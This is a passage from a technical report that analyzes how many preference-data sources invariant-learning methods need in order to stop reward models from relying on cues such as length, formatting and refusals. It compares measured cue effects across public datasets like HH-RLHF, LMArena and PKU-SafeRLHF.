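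*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) turns a similar idea into a single objective. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error if the remaining errors correlate with any selected variable in any environment. IRMv1 computes only one number per environment, for the output as a whole, so a mixture of cues can go unpenalized.

In the earlier example, two sources had length and formatting effects of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5), and a mixture of the two cues passed the IRM test. If length and formatting are measured as separate variables, the best logistic coefficients are 1.0 and 0.6 in the first source and 0.8 and 1.0 in the second. No single pair of coefficients is best in both sources, so a method that checks each variable separately rejects the mixture.

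By the same calculation, two sources are enough for any number of measured cues in the Gaussian model with equal variances, provided that every cue's effect differs between the sources. A learner that selects variables will still keep a cue that has the same effect in both. It needs far fewer sources than a learner that builds its own features because it has only a finite number of subsets to test, whereas the other learner can mix cues in infinitely many proportions.

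However, the list has to include what the judges ought to reward. If it contains only length, formatting and jargon, and all three vary, no selection passes, leaving no variables to predict with. Developers could add correctness ratings from another language model, but those ratings may also have a length bias. Selecting among measured variables therefore seems more useful for finding which cues vary than for training the reward model.

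### When the features are nonlinear

Most reward models have nonlinear features. For such features, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves (Theorem 6.1) that a predictor can look invariant on nearly all the training data and still behave like one trained on pooled data when the test data is far from the training data. The proof constructs such a predictor. The simplified version of the theorem assumes that every cue has variance 1.

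1. The cues in each source cluster around one center for each label, +μ_e or −μ_e. With d_e cues, most points lie at a distance of about √d_e from their center. Draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e) around each center, with ε greater than 1, so that nearly all training points fall inside a ball.
2. Inside the balls, let the predictor use only the invariant features. Outside them, let it use the invariant features and the cues, with the weights that pooled training would give.
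3. The share of training points outside the balls is at most p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8). For 100 cues and ε = 2, this is about four points in a million.
4. Only these points contribute to the penalty. Because the penalty squares the gradient, it is proportional to p², multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of cues and the size of their means. On the same points the cues lower the ordinary loss. That gain shrinks only in proportion to p, so for small p the training objective can favor this predictor over the truly invariant one.
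5. Now take a test source whose center is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e away from every training center. Almost all its points lie outside the balls, so the predictor matches pooled training on all but a share q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π) of them. With four training sources and δ = 3, q is about 0.0002.
6. If the cues in the test source point the other way, and strongly enough to outweigh the invariant features, the predictor is wrong more than 97.5% − q of the time. This last step also requires the training sources to be similar enough that the pooled cue weights work reasonably well in each.

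The theorem's bound is too weak to be useful for a reward model with only a few cues. With ε = 2, the bound on p is 54% for five cues and doesn't fall below 1% until there are 37. A language model's hidden layers could encode that many, but the theorem also requires the test source to be more than √d_e away, which means a root-mean-square shift of more than one standard deviation per cue. If cue effects are around 0.5, as in the example above, another public preference dataset would seldom be that far away. Answers from a language model trained against the reward model are more likely to be, since such training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

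Kamath and colleagues object that the environments in the construction barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorize them. Preference datasets overlap heavily, at least in length and formatting. The theorem also proves only that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, not that ordinary training would find it.

Additional sources rule this predictor out only if they nearly cover the range of cues that will occur in use, and according to the paper, pooled training could then be expected to do as well. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) states a similar condition, that every combination of causal and spurious factors must occur somewhere in the training data and the predictor must be the best possible one in every training source. If five cues and quality can each be high or low, there are 64 combinations. The condition doesn't specify a number of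 sources. Ten datasets would fail the coverage requirement if none contained a short, excellent answer, whereas a single dataset with all 64 combinations would meet it.

Vuong and colleagues add that developers can't verify this condition with few sources. They also argue that training methods that enforce invariance may discard information about the causal factor, which a predictor needs in order to generalize. ISR-Mean does this in the quality example, where it discards the only useful feature.

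### When two sources are enough but IRMv1 still fails

The two-bit model that Kamath and colleagues used to analyze Colored MNIST also applies to preferences. Suppose that in every pair, one response is correct and the other is not, and one is longer. The judge prefers the correct response with the same probability in every source, while the probability of preferring the longer one varies by source. Given the judge's choice, which response is correct is independent of which is longer.

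Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different sources are enough to identify all the invariant predictors in this model. Under the original definition of IRM, only two predictors are invariant, one that uses correctness alone and one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 can still select a different predictor.

The earlier example of this failure used squared loss, but Kamath and colleagues report that it also occurs with logistic loss, which reward models use. In one of their cases, translated to preferences, the correct response wins 95% of the time in both sources, and the longer response wins 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. These are the margins and losses, calculated here from those rates:

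| Training | Margin if the correct response is longer | Margin if it is shorter | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.68 | 1.21 | 0.142 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 4.99 | 0.90 | 0.144 |
| Correctness only | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.199 |

The length bonus is half the difference between the two margins. It is 1.73 with pooled training and 2.04 with IRMv1, so the penalty makes the length bias 18% larger. The objective favors the IRMv1 solution over the correctness-only predictor because the IRMv1 solution has exactly the right scale in both sources and a much lower loss.

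More sources of the same kind wouldn't help here either, because for fixed margins the derivative in the penalty is a linear function of the probability that the longer response wins. If the derivative is zero at 90% and 80%, it is zero at every other probability too. Another source can only change which solution has the lowest average loss. In the squared-loss example, where the correct response wins 90% of the time, the correctness-only predictor has the lowest loss if the longer response wins between 29% and 71% of the time, averaged over sources. A developer would need datasets in which judges are indifferent to length or prefer short answers.

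Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST, using the noise levels from the squared-loss example. IRMv1 and pooled training performed about equally on the test environment, so the penalty neither helped nor did the harm that the exact solution predicts.

More sources can make the strict constraint harder to satisfy. In a variant where the constraint uses exact probabilities, Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by changing how often the digit disagreed with the label in three environments, from 25% in all three to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The constrained method then learned to output zero for everything. Two margins have to satisfy three equations, which they almost never will with real data. A finite λ allows small violations, so IRMv1 is less fragile in this respect.

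Even the original definition can select the wrong predictor when more than one predictor is invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two features, each of which predicts the label with a coefficient of 0.3 in every environment. The first feature has a squared loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, which has a higher loss than the first wherever θ is positive. Adding more training environments with negative θ doesn't change this choice.

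Two sources can be enough for the original definition outside the two-bit model too. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough if the number of possible inputs is finite and one analytic function generates the whole family of environments. Analytic functions are so smooth that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. If the family is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be too few. Public preference datasets differ in judges, prompts and models all at once, so there is no reason to expect an analytic function to connect them.

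### How many randomly drawn sources a reward model needs

The counts so far concern removing cues. A developer might instead ask how many sources it takes to find a reward model that works on most sources of the same general kind. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, answer this with a quantity they call the *domain shattering dimension*. (A domain is a source in the terms used here.)

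Given an error threshold τ and a margin α, a reward model passes a source if its error there is below τ − α and fails if its error is above τ. A set of sources is *shattered* if, for every pattern of passes and failures across the set, some candidate model produces that pattern. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

In an example with a threshold of 30%, a margin of 5 percentage points, and two datasets, four candidate models have error rates of (20%, 20%), (20%, 40%), (40%, 20%), and (40%, 40%). They produce all four patterns, so the dimension is 2. It can't be 3, because producing all eight patterns on three datasets would require at least eight models.

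The learner picks the candidate whose worst error across the n training sources is lowest. If some candidate is comfortably below τ − α everywhere, then with probability 1 − δ the share of new sources on which the chosen model's error exceeds τ is at most of the order of

(d·log² n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where d is the domain shattering dimension. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better than (d + log(1/δ))/n, at least if a few extra domains join the family. Neither formula gives its constant. With the constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, take d = 2, a confidence of 95%, and a goal of failing on at most 10% of new sources. The upper formula then gives about 980 sources and the lower one 50. With four sources the upper formula exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

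Pooled training can fail at this task because it minimizes average error. Dwork and colleagues compare a model that is wrong 30% of the time on every domain with one that is never wrong on half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip, on the other half. Pooled training selects the second model because its average error is only 25%.

Similarity between sources reduces the number needed to do well on new ones, but it has the opposite effect for IRM. If every candidate reward model has nearly the same error on all sources, the domain shattering dimension is at most 1. When all judges like long answers equally, for example, a reward model that favors length does well on the entire family of sources, and one source is enough to find it. A reward model can therefore do well on many new datasets and still rely on a cue such as length.

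Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study predictors that may return several labels. For a preference pair, this would mean answering "either" in doubtful cases. They show that the corresponding dimension is infinite for linear predictors with two or more features, unless the domains are restricted. Dwork and colleagues get a finite number for the same kind of predictors because of their margin α, and their bound grows without limit as α shrinks to zero. For Gaussian domains whose covariance matrices differ only in scale, Tsibulsky and colleagues need on the order of k²·(m + log(k/δ))/ε² domains, where k is the number of labels, m the number of features and ε the tolerated share of failures. With two labels, five features, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and ε = 10%, that is about 3,500 domains, again with the constant set to 1.

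Both results assume that the training sources are independent random draws from the population in which the model will be used. Three or four public preference datasets don't meet this assumption, because developers choose them for being well known, free to use and similar in purpose, and some share prompts, responses or AI judges. It is also unclear what the population would be. It could be all existing datasets, all possible groups of judges, or the future users of one chatbot.

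Random sampling would matter even for the simpler task of checking a finished reward model. If the model fails on 20% of all sources, four randomly drawn sources would include none of those failures 41% of the time. To be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than 10% of sources, a developer would have to see it pass on all of 29 randomly drawn ones. This calculation doesn't work for hand-picked datasets, because the selection may have excluded the sources on which the model fails.

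### The counts compared

In this table, d_e is the number of independent cue dimensions, as before.

| Result | Main assumption | Sources needed | Fit to preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean, Wang and colleagues | Linear features; invariant features have the same mean, given the label, in every source | d_e + 1 | Poor if quality gaps between responses differ by dataset |
| ISR-Cov, Wang and colleagues | As above, but for the spread; the spread of the cues differs | 2 | Poor for the same reason; unstable if spreads are similar |
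| Multi-class version, Wang and Balasubramaniam | Each of k classes adds information | About d_e/k + 1 | No saving, because the two labels mirror each other |
| Matching in rounds, Chen and colleagues | Cue covariances vary at random in every direction | Order of log d_e | Little saving with few cues; random variation unlikely |
| Invariant models, Peters and colleagues | Relevant variables are measured | No minimum for valid intervals | Usable for measured cues, but quality is hard to measure |
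| Separate check of each variable, as in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* | Gaussian model with equal variances; every cue's effect differs (calculated above) | 2 | Same limit |
| Theorem 6.1, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* | Nonlinear features, many cues, distant test data | No fixed number | Relevant mainly when a language model trains against the reward |
| Coverage, Vuong and colleagues | Every combination of causal and spurious factors occurs | No fixed number | Developers can't verify it with few sources |
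| Two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues | One binary cue, one binary invariant feature | 2 for the original definition; for IRMv1 even infinitely many can fail | Close to correctness against length; the failure also occurs with logistic loss |
| Domain shattering dimension d, Dwork and colleagues | Random draw of sources; one model does well on all | Order of d divided by the tolerated share of failures, with logarithmic factors | Public datasets aren't a random draw |
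| Set-valued predictors, Tsibulsky and colleagues | Random draw; Gaussian domains | Thousands in the example above | Same problem |

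## Measuring the cues in preference datasets and how far sources differ

To apply the counting rules, a developer has to know which cues the judges in each source respond to and how strongly. Several research groups have measured this for the best-known public datasets. The datasets conflict sharply on refusals and tone, but those collected for helpfulness differ much less on length.

### The datasets and what they share

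The table lists datasets that a developer might combine. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes the dataset in the last row, which was released the same year.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Who judged | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
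| HH-RLHF | 2022 | about 160,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Early Anthropic models |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | 2023 | 4.8 million pairs | Forum users, by voting | Users of Reddit and Stack Exchange |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | about 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | 17 models |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | about 83,000 pairs | People, assisted by AI | Llama-family models |
| PRISM | 2024 | about 8,000 conversations | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | 21 models |
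| Tulu 3 mixture (8B version) | 2024 | about 273,000 pairs | GPT-4o | Many models, including Tulu's own |
| LMArena | 2024–25 | about 240,000 votes in two large releases | Visitors to the site | Dozens of commercial and open models |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | about 200,000 comparisons | Annotators in five countries | One model, prompted for diverse values |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 samples | Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries | 17 models |
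| *From Normative Frameworks* dataset | 2026 | 5,386 pairs | Experts | Experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of pairs; models wrote the rejected ones |

Another release of 2026, *compar:IA* (2026), comes from the French government, which runs an arena like LMArena for prompts in French.

Some of these datasets overlap, as do many others that look separate. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHFlow, a mixture of 700,000 pairs that merges HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and several more. HH-RLHF therefore hardly counts as a second environment when added to RLHFlow. Preference Dissection, which *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses, consists of 5,240 pairs taken from Chatbot Arena. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference both draw on existing collections such as HelpSteer2,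 according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

Sources can also share prompts or judges. HelpSteer2 and the code and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3 take their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users volunteered, and the Tulu 3 mixture reuses prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the responses in the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets and in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Because GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, three datasets that it judged probably share that bias.

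Conversely, one release can contain several groups of judges. Scale AI managed the annotators for three of HelpSteer3's four subsets, and another company, Translated, managed those for the multilingual subset. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's more often rated one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that training by the vendor or easier prompts could explain the difference.

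A cue can only show up in a dataset if the prompts bring it out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement, extracted 41,787 examples from three datasets. Most of the HH-RLHF examples concerned facts, while Community Alignment had more about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. More users made invalid claims in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. A preference for answers that agree with a mistaken user would therefore be easier to detect in Chatbot Arena, even if the judges of both datasets had it equally.

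### How Movva and colleagues find preferences in response pairs

The most detailed comparison of these datasets is *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. They analyzed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit only), PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed non-English prompts and, as far as they could, questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and code. Their method has three steps and does not start from a list of suspected cues.

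1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract the numbers for one response from those for the other, then train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for an average pair.
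2. A language model looks at five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes what distinguishes the two responses, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 pairs that the first hasn't seen. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its activations.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the probability that a response wins, holding the difference in word count constant. They control for length because earlier work, notably a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, had already shown that judges in many datasets favor long answers.

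The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, since judges can't reveal a preference between two responses that don't differ. Neither step uses the judges' choices. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew responses independently from 21 models, and these differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, and these differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

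Movva and colleagues measured how much the features miss by comparing predictions made from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | AUC from the features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
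|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average is 67%, which is impressive for about four active features per pair. The features also agree fairly well with the reasons people give. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random. But in HH-RLHF, a reward model can learn a great deal that these features don't describe, and some of it may be cues.

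The effects are correlations, so judges may reject responses with a feature because of something else that tends to accompany it. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability do badly, and Movva and colleagues think this is mainly because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. One rejected response answered a beginner's question about building a website by recommending a host that runs on renewable energy.

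### Where the judges agree and where they conflict

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, refusing a request has an effect of −31 points. The two responses are symmetric, so a refusal wins about 34.5% of the time against a response of equal length that doesn't refuse, which wins the other 65.5%.

The table lists the closest matching features from the paper's appendix, with signs set so that a positive number means the judges favor the trait.

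| Dataset | Refusing | Structured formatting | Direct or definite answer | Informal or humorous tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | −31 | +19 | +21 | positive |
| Tulu 3 mixture | −10 | +13 | +41 | +12 |
| Reddit | – | – | +8 | +7 |
| Community Alignment | – | +48 | +36 | – |
| PRISM | – | −5 | +10 | −9 |
| HH-RLHF | +14 | – | +14 | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +34 | +12 | +9 | −5 |

A dash means no closely comparable feature was found. Each dataset's features come from a separate autoencoder, so the traits grouped in a column are similar rather than identical. For example, the informality effect in HH-RLHF is largely about profanity, and the refusal effect on LMArena covers every kind of request. Single-digit effects may be within sampling error.

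Direct answers do well in every dataset. Movva and colleagues say the same of structured formatting (headings and lists instead of paragraphs), which has the largest effect of all in Community Alignment. Their appendix shows a small exception in PRISM, where responses without lists have a 5-point advantage.

Annotators of the same dataset can disagree even when their average preference is strong. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, and that this preference varies with age, education and gender.

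Judges in different datasets disagree most about refusals. LMArena's visitors vote against them, often when the other chatbot has produced something sexual or harmful, while the judges of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF prefer them. The datasets also differ on tone, which Movva and colleagues compared more cleanly by having a language model look for the same 12 traits in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt its chances in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena, but in PRISM it has the most negative effect of any trait tested. A critical stance, with an emphasis on harms, helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment.

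On these traits, Reddit and LMArena usually fall on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Because the five datasets tend to split into these two groups, they may supply less variety than their number suggests.

### Length effects on one scale

Length has its own table because Movva and colleagues held it constant. The best set of comparable figures is in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* by Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), which reports how often the chosen response is the longer one. If we ignore pairs of equal length, doubling that percentage and subtracting 100 gives the gap in win rate between longer and shorter responses, on the same scale as the effects above. The row for all of HH-RLHF averages its two parts, weighted by size. The figure in the first row, for a pool of 155,000 pairs labeled by people, comes from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse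 Sources* (2026).

| Source | Longer response chosen | Gap in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-155k pool | at most 60% | at most +19 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 59% | +18 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 56% | +12 |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | +12 |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 55% | +9 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 43% | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | −24 |
| RAIL (a responsible-AI dataset) | 34% | −32 |

The helpfulness datasets favor longer responses and lie within 3 percentage points of one another. The harmlessness datasets favor shorter ones, probably in part because refusals are shorter than harmful answers. If so, this preference doesn't show that the judges dislike length itself. Movva and colleagues held word count constant in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that brief, undetailed replies did badly.

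HH-RLHF looks almost neutral on length because its two parts offset each other. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the dataset's length bias modest because chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Those averages seem to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both, since Le and colleagues put the chosen responses at only 38 to 56 tokens. The 16-character difference is therefore a larger share of the response than of the whole text.

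In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared average word counts instead. They found that chosen responses were 13% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, 20% longer in a release of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and 36% longer in AlpacaEval.

Filtering a dataset can change these numbers even when the judges stay the same. *High-Value Training Data* tested methods that keep only the examples estimated to be most useful for a target task, in this case science and technology questions. One method, TracIn, kept a tenth of the Human-155k pool. The shorter response won 80.6% of the pairs it kept, compared with 40.3% in the full pool. Developers should therefore measure cue effects on the version of the dataset they will use for training.

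Two datasets can have the same length effect and still not be interchangeable. HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback have the same share, 56%, but Le and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback was right on 71.3% of HelpSteer3's test pairs, against 79.3% when trained on HelpSteer3. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, training on HelpSteer3 instead of UltraFeedback lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Prompts, response models and judges all differ between the two datasets, so we can't tell from these results what causes the loss in accuracy.

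### Building a table of cue effects

To apply the distance rule, a developer needs to measure every cue the same way in every source. A reasonable procedure, put together here from standard statistical tools, has five steps.

1. List the cues and decide how to detect each one. A script can count words, list items and links, while a language model can judge tone, as Movva and colleagues had one do.
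2. In each source, regress the judges' choices on all the cues together, along with some measure of quality such as correctness. Scale each cue by its spread. The coefficients for one source form its effect vector. A joint regression helps to keep a refusal effect from passing for a length effect.
3. Estimate the sampling error by repeatedly resampling prompts, not pairs, and repeating the regression.
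4. Subtract the average vector from each source's vector and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the sources differ most, then the next, and so on.
5. Shuffle the source labels among the prompts many times and repeat steps 2 and 4. Count only the directions along which the real sources differ more than 95% of the shuffled ones do.

The count can't exceed the number of sources minus one. It is rough because shuffling tests the first direction more reliably than the later ones.

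A cell should be blank if responses in that source never differ on the cue, because a zero would mean that the judges saw the difference and were indifferent. For example, HelpSteer3 excludes potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so it provides almost no evidence about refusals and shouldn't count as a source for that cue.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same detectors to every dataset, so their figures can serve as a small worked example. Each entry is the percentage of chosen responses with the pattern minus the percentage of rejected responses with it. This report calculates the standard errors from the number of pairs, treating all responses as independent.

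| Source | Pairs | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 49,865 | +2.75 ± 0.24 | +0.12 ± 0.07 | +0.85 ± 0.16 |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | +1.50 ± 0.14 | +0.26 ± 0.04 | +0.97 ± 0.10 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | −1.46 ± 0.24 | +0.85 ± 0.09 | −0.79 ± 0.18 |

UltraFeedback differs from Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval on all three cues, by at least five standard errors each time, which gives one clear direction in which the sources differ. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval differ from each other only on exclamation marks, by 1.25 points (about 4.5 standard errors), which would be a second, weaker direction.

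But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, each answered by up to 258 models and compared with the same GPT-4 answer, so its pairs aren't independent and its true standard errors are larger than those in the table. If each prompt counted only once, which is the extreme case, the error on exclamation marks would be about 2 points and the second direction would be indistinguishable from noise. There are three cues, but these three sources span only one direction with confidence, and at most two.

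Sources can differ significantly on each cue even when their differences all lie along a single line. When the refusal effect is plotted against the effect of direct answers, LMArena is at (−31, +21), HH-RLHF at (+14, +14) and PKU-SafeRLHF at (+34, +9). With 10,000 pairs from each, LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF would differ by more than three standard errors on both traits. But HH-RLHF lies 1.3 points from the line between them, which is less than its sampling error of about 2 points. Adding it as a third source would therefore add no detectable new direction, and a composite of the two traits could still have nearly the same effect in all three. The Tulu 3 mixture, at (−10, +41), lies 24 points above the line and would be a better third source, although its feature for direct answers is active in only 7% of pairs and is defined a little differently.

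Smaller differences between sources take more data to detect. Separating length shares of 56% and 59% by two standard errors takes about 2,200 pairs per source, and separating 56% and 57% takes about 20,000. Rarer traits also need more pairs. If a trait distinguishes the responses in only 10% of pairs, then with 10,000 pairs per source, the effects have to differ by about 9 points on the win-rate scale to be separated. The conflicts over refusals are well above that threshold, but many single-digit differences between datasets would fall below it.

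In the length table, the shares for the helpful part of HH-RLHF and for HelpSteer3 differ by 3 points. That difference would be 1.5 standard errors if the shares came from the test splits, and more than 7 if they came from the training splits. The training splits have more data, which makes the difference easier to detect but does not make it larger. Rounding to whole percentages could also shift the difference by a point.

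### A cautious range for the number of cues

A cautious estimate of d_e, the number of independent cue dimensions, is 5 to 30 for a reward model trained on general public datasets. No study has measured d_e directly, so this range is a judgment based on several indirect counts.

- Bharadwaj and colleagues found five cues in one collection, and they had chosen in advance which ones to look for.
- An earlier workshop version of Movva's paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that text embeddings can predict.
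- In the final paper, the number of features with a significant effect ranges from 7 in LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF to 29 in Community Alignment.
- Preference Dissection labels each pair on 29 predefined criteria.

By Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, this range would require between six and 31 sources.

The estimate could be too high because many features overlap. Headings, lists and length tend to rise together, so ten named cues might amount to four or five independent dimensions. It could also be too low, because most of the preferences Movva and colleagues found were specific to one dataset, and the seven datasets together have 98 significant features. Even after merging duplicates, the combined list would probably be longer than the list for any single dataset.

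The counts also depend on researchers' choices. Movva and colleagues used 32 features because larger autoencoders produced redundant ones, but note that more diverse datasets may need more. Community Alignment is their largest dataset, and large samples make small effects significant, which may partly explain its count of 29. In HH-RLHF, the features capture only 30% of the reward model's gain over chance, so the list is clearly incomplete there.

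Not every significant feature is a cue. A reward model should mostly reward direct answers, and it should often reward refusing a dangerous request. Somebody has to decide which features count as bias, and *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for annotators' biases, argues that the people affected should take part in that decision. Cues can also be hard to count. In the 2026 dataset from *From Normative Frameworks*, experts wrote nearly all the preferred answers and models wrote the rejected ones, so any consistent difference between human and machine writing predicts the label. Those differences could count as one cue, "written by a person", or as dozens of small ones.

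The fact that the available sources differ in few ways is not a good reason to lower the estimate. If five datasets differ mostly along one axis, from casual to formal, they can reveal little about other cues. Those cues may vary among future users even though they barely vary among the judges in these datasets.

### Which preferences would survive

Invariant learning can discard a preference that developers want, such as a preference for refusals. Based on the win rates above, the best reward bonus for refusing is −0.64 on LMArena, +0.28 in HH-RLHF and +0.71 in PKU-SafeRLHF. No single bonus suits all three, so a learner that strictly satisfied the invariance constraint would have to ignore refusals, except as part of a feature that combined them with others. Training on the pooled datasets, with equal numbers of relevant pairs from each, would keep a small bonus of +0.11.

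Dropping LMArena would not solve the problem. The judges of both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favor refusals, so pooled training on equal numbers of pairs from each would give refusals a bonus of 0.49. The invariance constraint would still rule out this bonus, because the two groups favor refusals to different degrees.

For a known conflict such as this one, correcting the labels is more direct. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model trained on the original LMArena data was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. One trained after 1,000 swaps was right on 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

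Invariant learning has the opposite failure with cues that every source rewards equally, because it keeps them in full. In both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, the longer response wins 56% of the time, so the best length bonus is 0.24 in each if length is the only cue. PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture reward formatting almost equally, with best bonuses of 0.24 and 0.26.

*BA-DPO* proves a closely parallel result for individual annotators. Its method trains a language model directly on preference pairs and assumes each annotator has a separate bias toward a declared attribute, such as length. The votes determine how the annotators' biases differ, but not their common level. If every annotator adds 1 to the score of a longer answer, the votes are the same as they would be if longer answers really were better by 1 and no annotator were biased. More votes from the same annotators can't show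 which is true, so the paper suggests using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased.

Sources from other fields or languages may not help with length, because judges there often favor longer answers too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, even when they were no better on safety-critical quality. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, when one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, language-model judges chose it about 60% of the time and people slightly more often. The French arena's creators list length, confidence and emojis among their voters' likely biases.

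## Computing how strong the penalty is when sources share a bias

In the public helpfulness datasets, the longer response wins between 56% and 59% of the time. With unlimited data, even differences this small can expose length as a cue, but they produce a very weak penalty. Suppose the longer response wins 60%, 62% and 64% of the time in three sources of equal size. For a model that uses only length, λ must exceed about 455 before ignoring length beats the pooled solution. If the rates are 80%, 60% and 40%, a λ of about 4.6 is enough. These λ values and the other worked examples below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results.

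### The penalty on preference pairs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which makes the IRMv1 penalty easy to write down. For a pair with margin m, multiplying the margin in the loss log(1 + e^−m) by the dummy variable w and differentiating at w = 1 gives −m·σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function. The gradient for source e is the average over its pairs,

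g_e = −mean of m·σ(−m),

and the penalty is λ times the square of g_e, averaged over the sources in the same way as the loss.

A pair that the model gets right with a margin of 2 contributes −0.24 to the gradient. A pair that it gets wrong by the same amount contributes +1.76. At this margin the model expects to be right 88% of the time, and if it is, the two kinds of pair cancel exactly. The gradient can therefore also be written as

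g_e = mean of (size of the margin) × (predicted win rate − actual win rate),

where both win rates refer to the response that the model scores higher. A positive gradient means that the model is overconfident in that source, and a negative one that it is underconfident.

A source may hold 40,000 pairs, but it adds only one number to the penalty, the gradient of its loss with respect to the scale of the model's output. If the model can rescale its own output, as a reward model with a linear last layer can, the gradients of equal-sized sources add up to zero at the pooled optimum, since otherwise a change of scale would lower the pooled loss. Three sources therefore provide only two independent numbers that can reveal a difference between them. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same limit geometrically for linear models, where each source's condition removes one dimension from the set of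 possible weights. With 4,096 weights in the last layer, four sources would leave about 4,092 dimensions of solutions that satisfy every condition.

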